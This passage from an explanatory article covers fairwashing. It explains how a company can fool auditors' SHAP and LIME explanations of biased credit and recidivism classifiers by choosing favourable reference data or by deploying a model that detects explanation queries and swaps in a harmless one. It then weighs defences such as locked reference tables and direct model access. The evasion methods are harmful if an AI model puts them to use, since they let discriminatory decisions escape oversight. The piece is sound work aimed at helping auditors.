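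The company selects records that make the sensitive feature look unimportant. It also keeps the sample's predictions close to those of the whole group, so the auditor's statistical tests don't flag the sample. Choosing records this way reduced the sensitive feature's contribution by up to 90 per cent. In one example from the census data, gender went from making the largest negative contribution to ranking sixth.

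The tree with two tests shows why comparing predictions may not expose the selection. A bank that wants to hide the effect of debt can send reference applicants who earn 50 and owe 9. The tree gives them the same prediction as applicants who earn 20 and owe 3, but using them as the reference cases reduces debt's contribution to zero.

### A model that detects explanation queries

An auditor who chooses the reference data can still be deceived if the company has changed the model. SHAP mixes an applicant's values with those of reference cases. LIME, a similar tool, adds random noise to the applicant's values and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs. Both tools create cases that could not exist, such as a person with a yearly income of 24 thousand but a monthly salary of 5 thousand.

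Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to distinguish such cases from real people. They then built a model that calculates

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

where f is a biased model and ψ is a harmless one. Real people get the biased decision, while the explanation tool mostly sees the harmless model. In the experiments, f used only race, or only gender on the German credit data. The table shows the results when ψ used a single harmless feature.

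| Data | LIME: harmless feature replaced the biased one at the top | SHAP: biased feature lost the top place | Real cases that kept the biased label, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The last column shows the drawback of fooling SHAP, which is that the detector mistook some real cases for artificial ones and so left them to the harmless model. The version that fooled LIME gave every real case the biased label. When ψ used two features, the attack on SHAP succeeded for only 67 per cent of COMPAS cases and 71 per cent of the crime data, because SHAP tends to spread importance over several features.

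A company can carry out this attack only if it controls the deployed model and has a sample of realistic data. It also has to guess which tool the auditor will use, since models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

The biased models were so extreme that an auditor could have exposed them without an explanation tool, by counting the labels that real people of each race or gender received. A model that gives race a small weight alongside legitimate factors would be harder to catch that way, because a gap between groups could have other causes.

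### Which defences work against which attacks?

The table below is an assessment based on how each attack works.

| Defence | Altered or selected reference data | Model that detects explanation queries | Fair-looking surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor selects the reference data | Stops it if the full table is genuine | No effect | No effect |
| Fidelity test on new cases | No effect | No effect | Weak evidence |
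| Exact SHAP values calculated from the trees | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Direct access to the deployed model and the original data | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

The auditor can require the bank to lock its complete table before the auditor chooses reference rows at random, so the bank can't pick favourable rows or alter the sample. This doesn't help against a model with a detector, because SHAP still makes artificial cases out of genuine rows. When Slack and colleagues changed the number of reference points from 10 to 5 or 15, their attack worked just as well.

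The auditor also has to specify how the table records each feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that common choices, such as grouping ages into bands or coding race in a certain way, can change a feature's apparent importance. A company could use this to hide discrimination without changing the model's decisions. For example, if age is split into ten columns, its importance may be divided among them, so that no single column ranks high.

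Fidelity tests, which measure how often a surrogate agrees with the forest, are one way to check for manipulation. In preliminary experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues found that their rule lists agreed with the forest slightly less often on new people than on the people the lists were made for. But an unmanipulated surrogate can also do a little worse on new cases, so a small drop isn't proof. Comparing the surrogate's gap between groups with the forest's gap for the same people is more informative. For the census data, the gap would be 0.058 for the surrogate and 0.13 for the forest.

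The bank could still argue that the forest's gap comes from legitimate differences in income or debt, and the auditor would need an explanation of the forest to judge that claim. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can observe the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

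For a tree ensemble, a program can calculate SHAP values exactly from the thresholds and leaves, which removes the error from sampling combinations of features. The values still depend on the reference cases, as they did for the tree with two tests. Laberge and colleagues note that the SHAP library's exact program and its program for trees both pick 100 reference rows at random when a table has more than 100, so an auditor should record which rows were used. An exact calculation with reference cases also combines feature values from different people, so a detector built into the model could still hide the bias.

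Some newer work tries to make explanation tools harder to fool. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against attacks like that of Slack and colleagues. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers attributions with a robustness certificate for ensembles whose members each see a random part of the input. In one test, attackers had altered film reviews to mislead the model. Removing the 10 per cent of words that the method rated most important changed the label in 98 per cent of cases, so the method had found words that affected the label. These tests used text and covered outsiders who tamper with inputs, not a company that controls both the model and the reference data.

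Direct access gives the auditor the most protection. An auditor with the saved forest and the original data can produce new explanations without relying on the bank's surrogate or its choice of rows. If the bank also provides the complete program that makes its decisions, the auditor can check it for a detector that switches between models.

The auditor can then check whether any two realistic applicants who differ only in nationality get different labels, a more precise question than SHAP can answer. The exact search that researchers use to find evasion attacks could be adapted to look for such a pair. Finding one would prove that the model uses nationality, whatever its SHAP values are. If a complete search found none, nationality would have no direct effect on any label, although a correlated feature could still stand in for it. The search may take too long on a large ensemble.

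Even direct access is useless if the bank gives the auditor one model and uses another to make decisions. The auditor should therefore take real applications that the live system has already decided, run them through the audited copy and check that the labels match.
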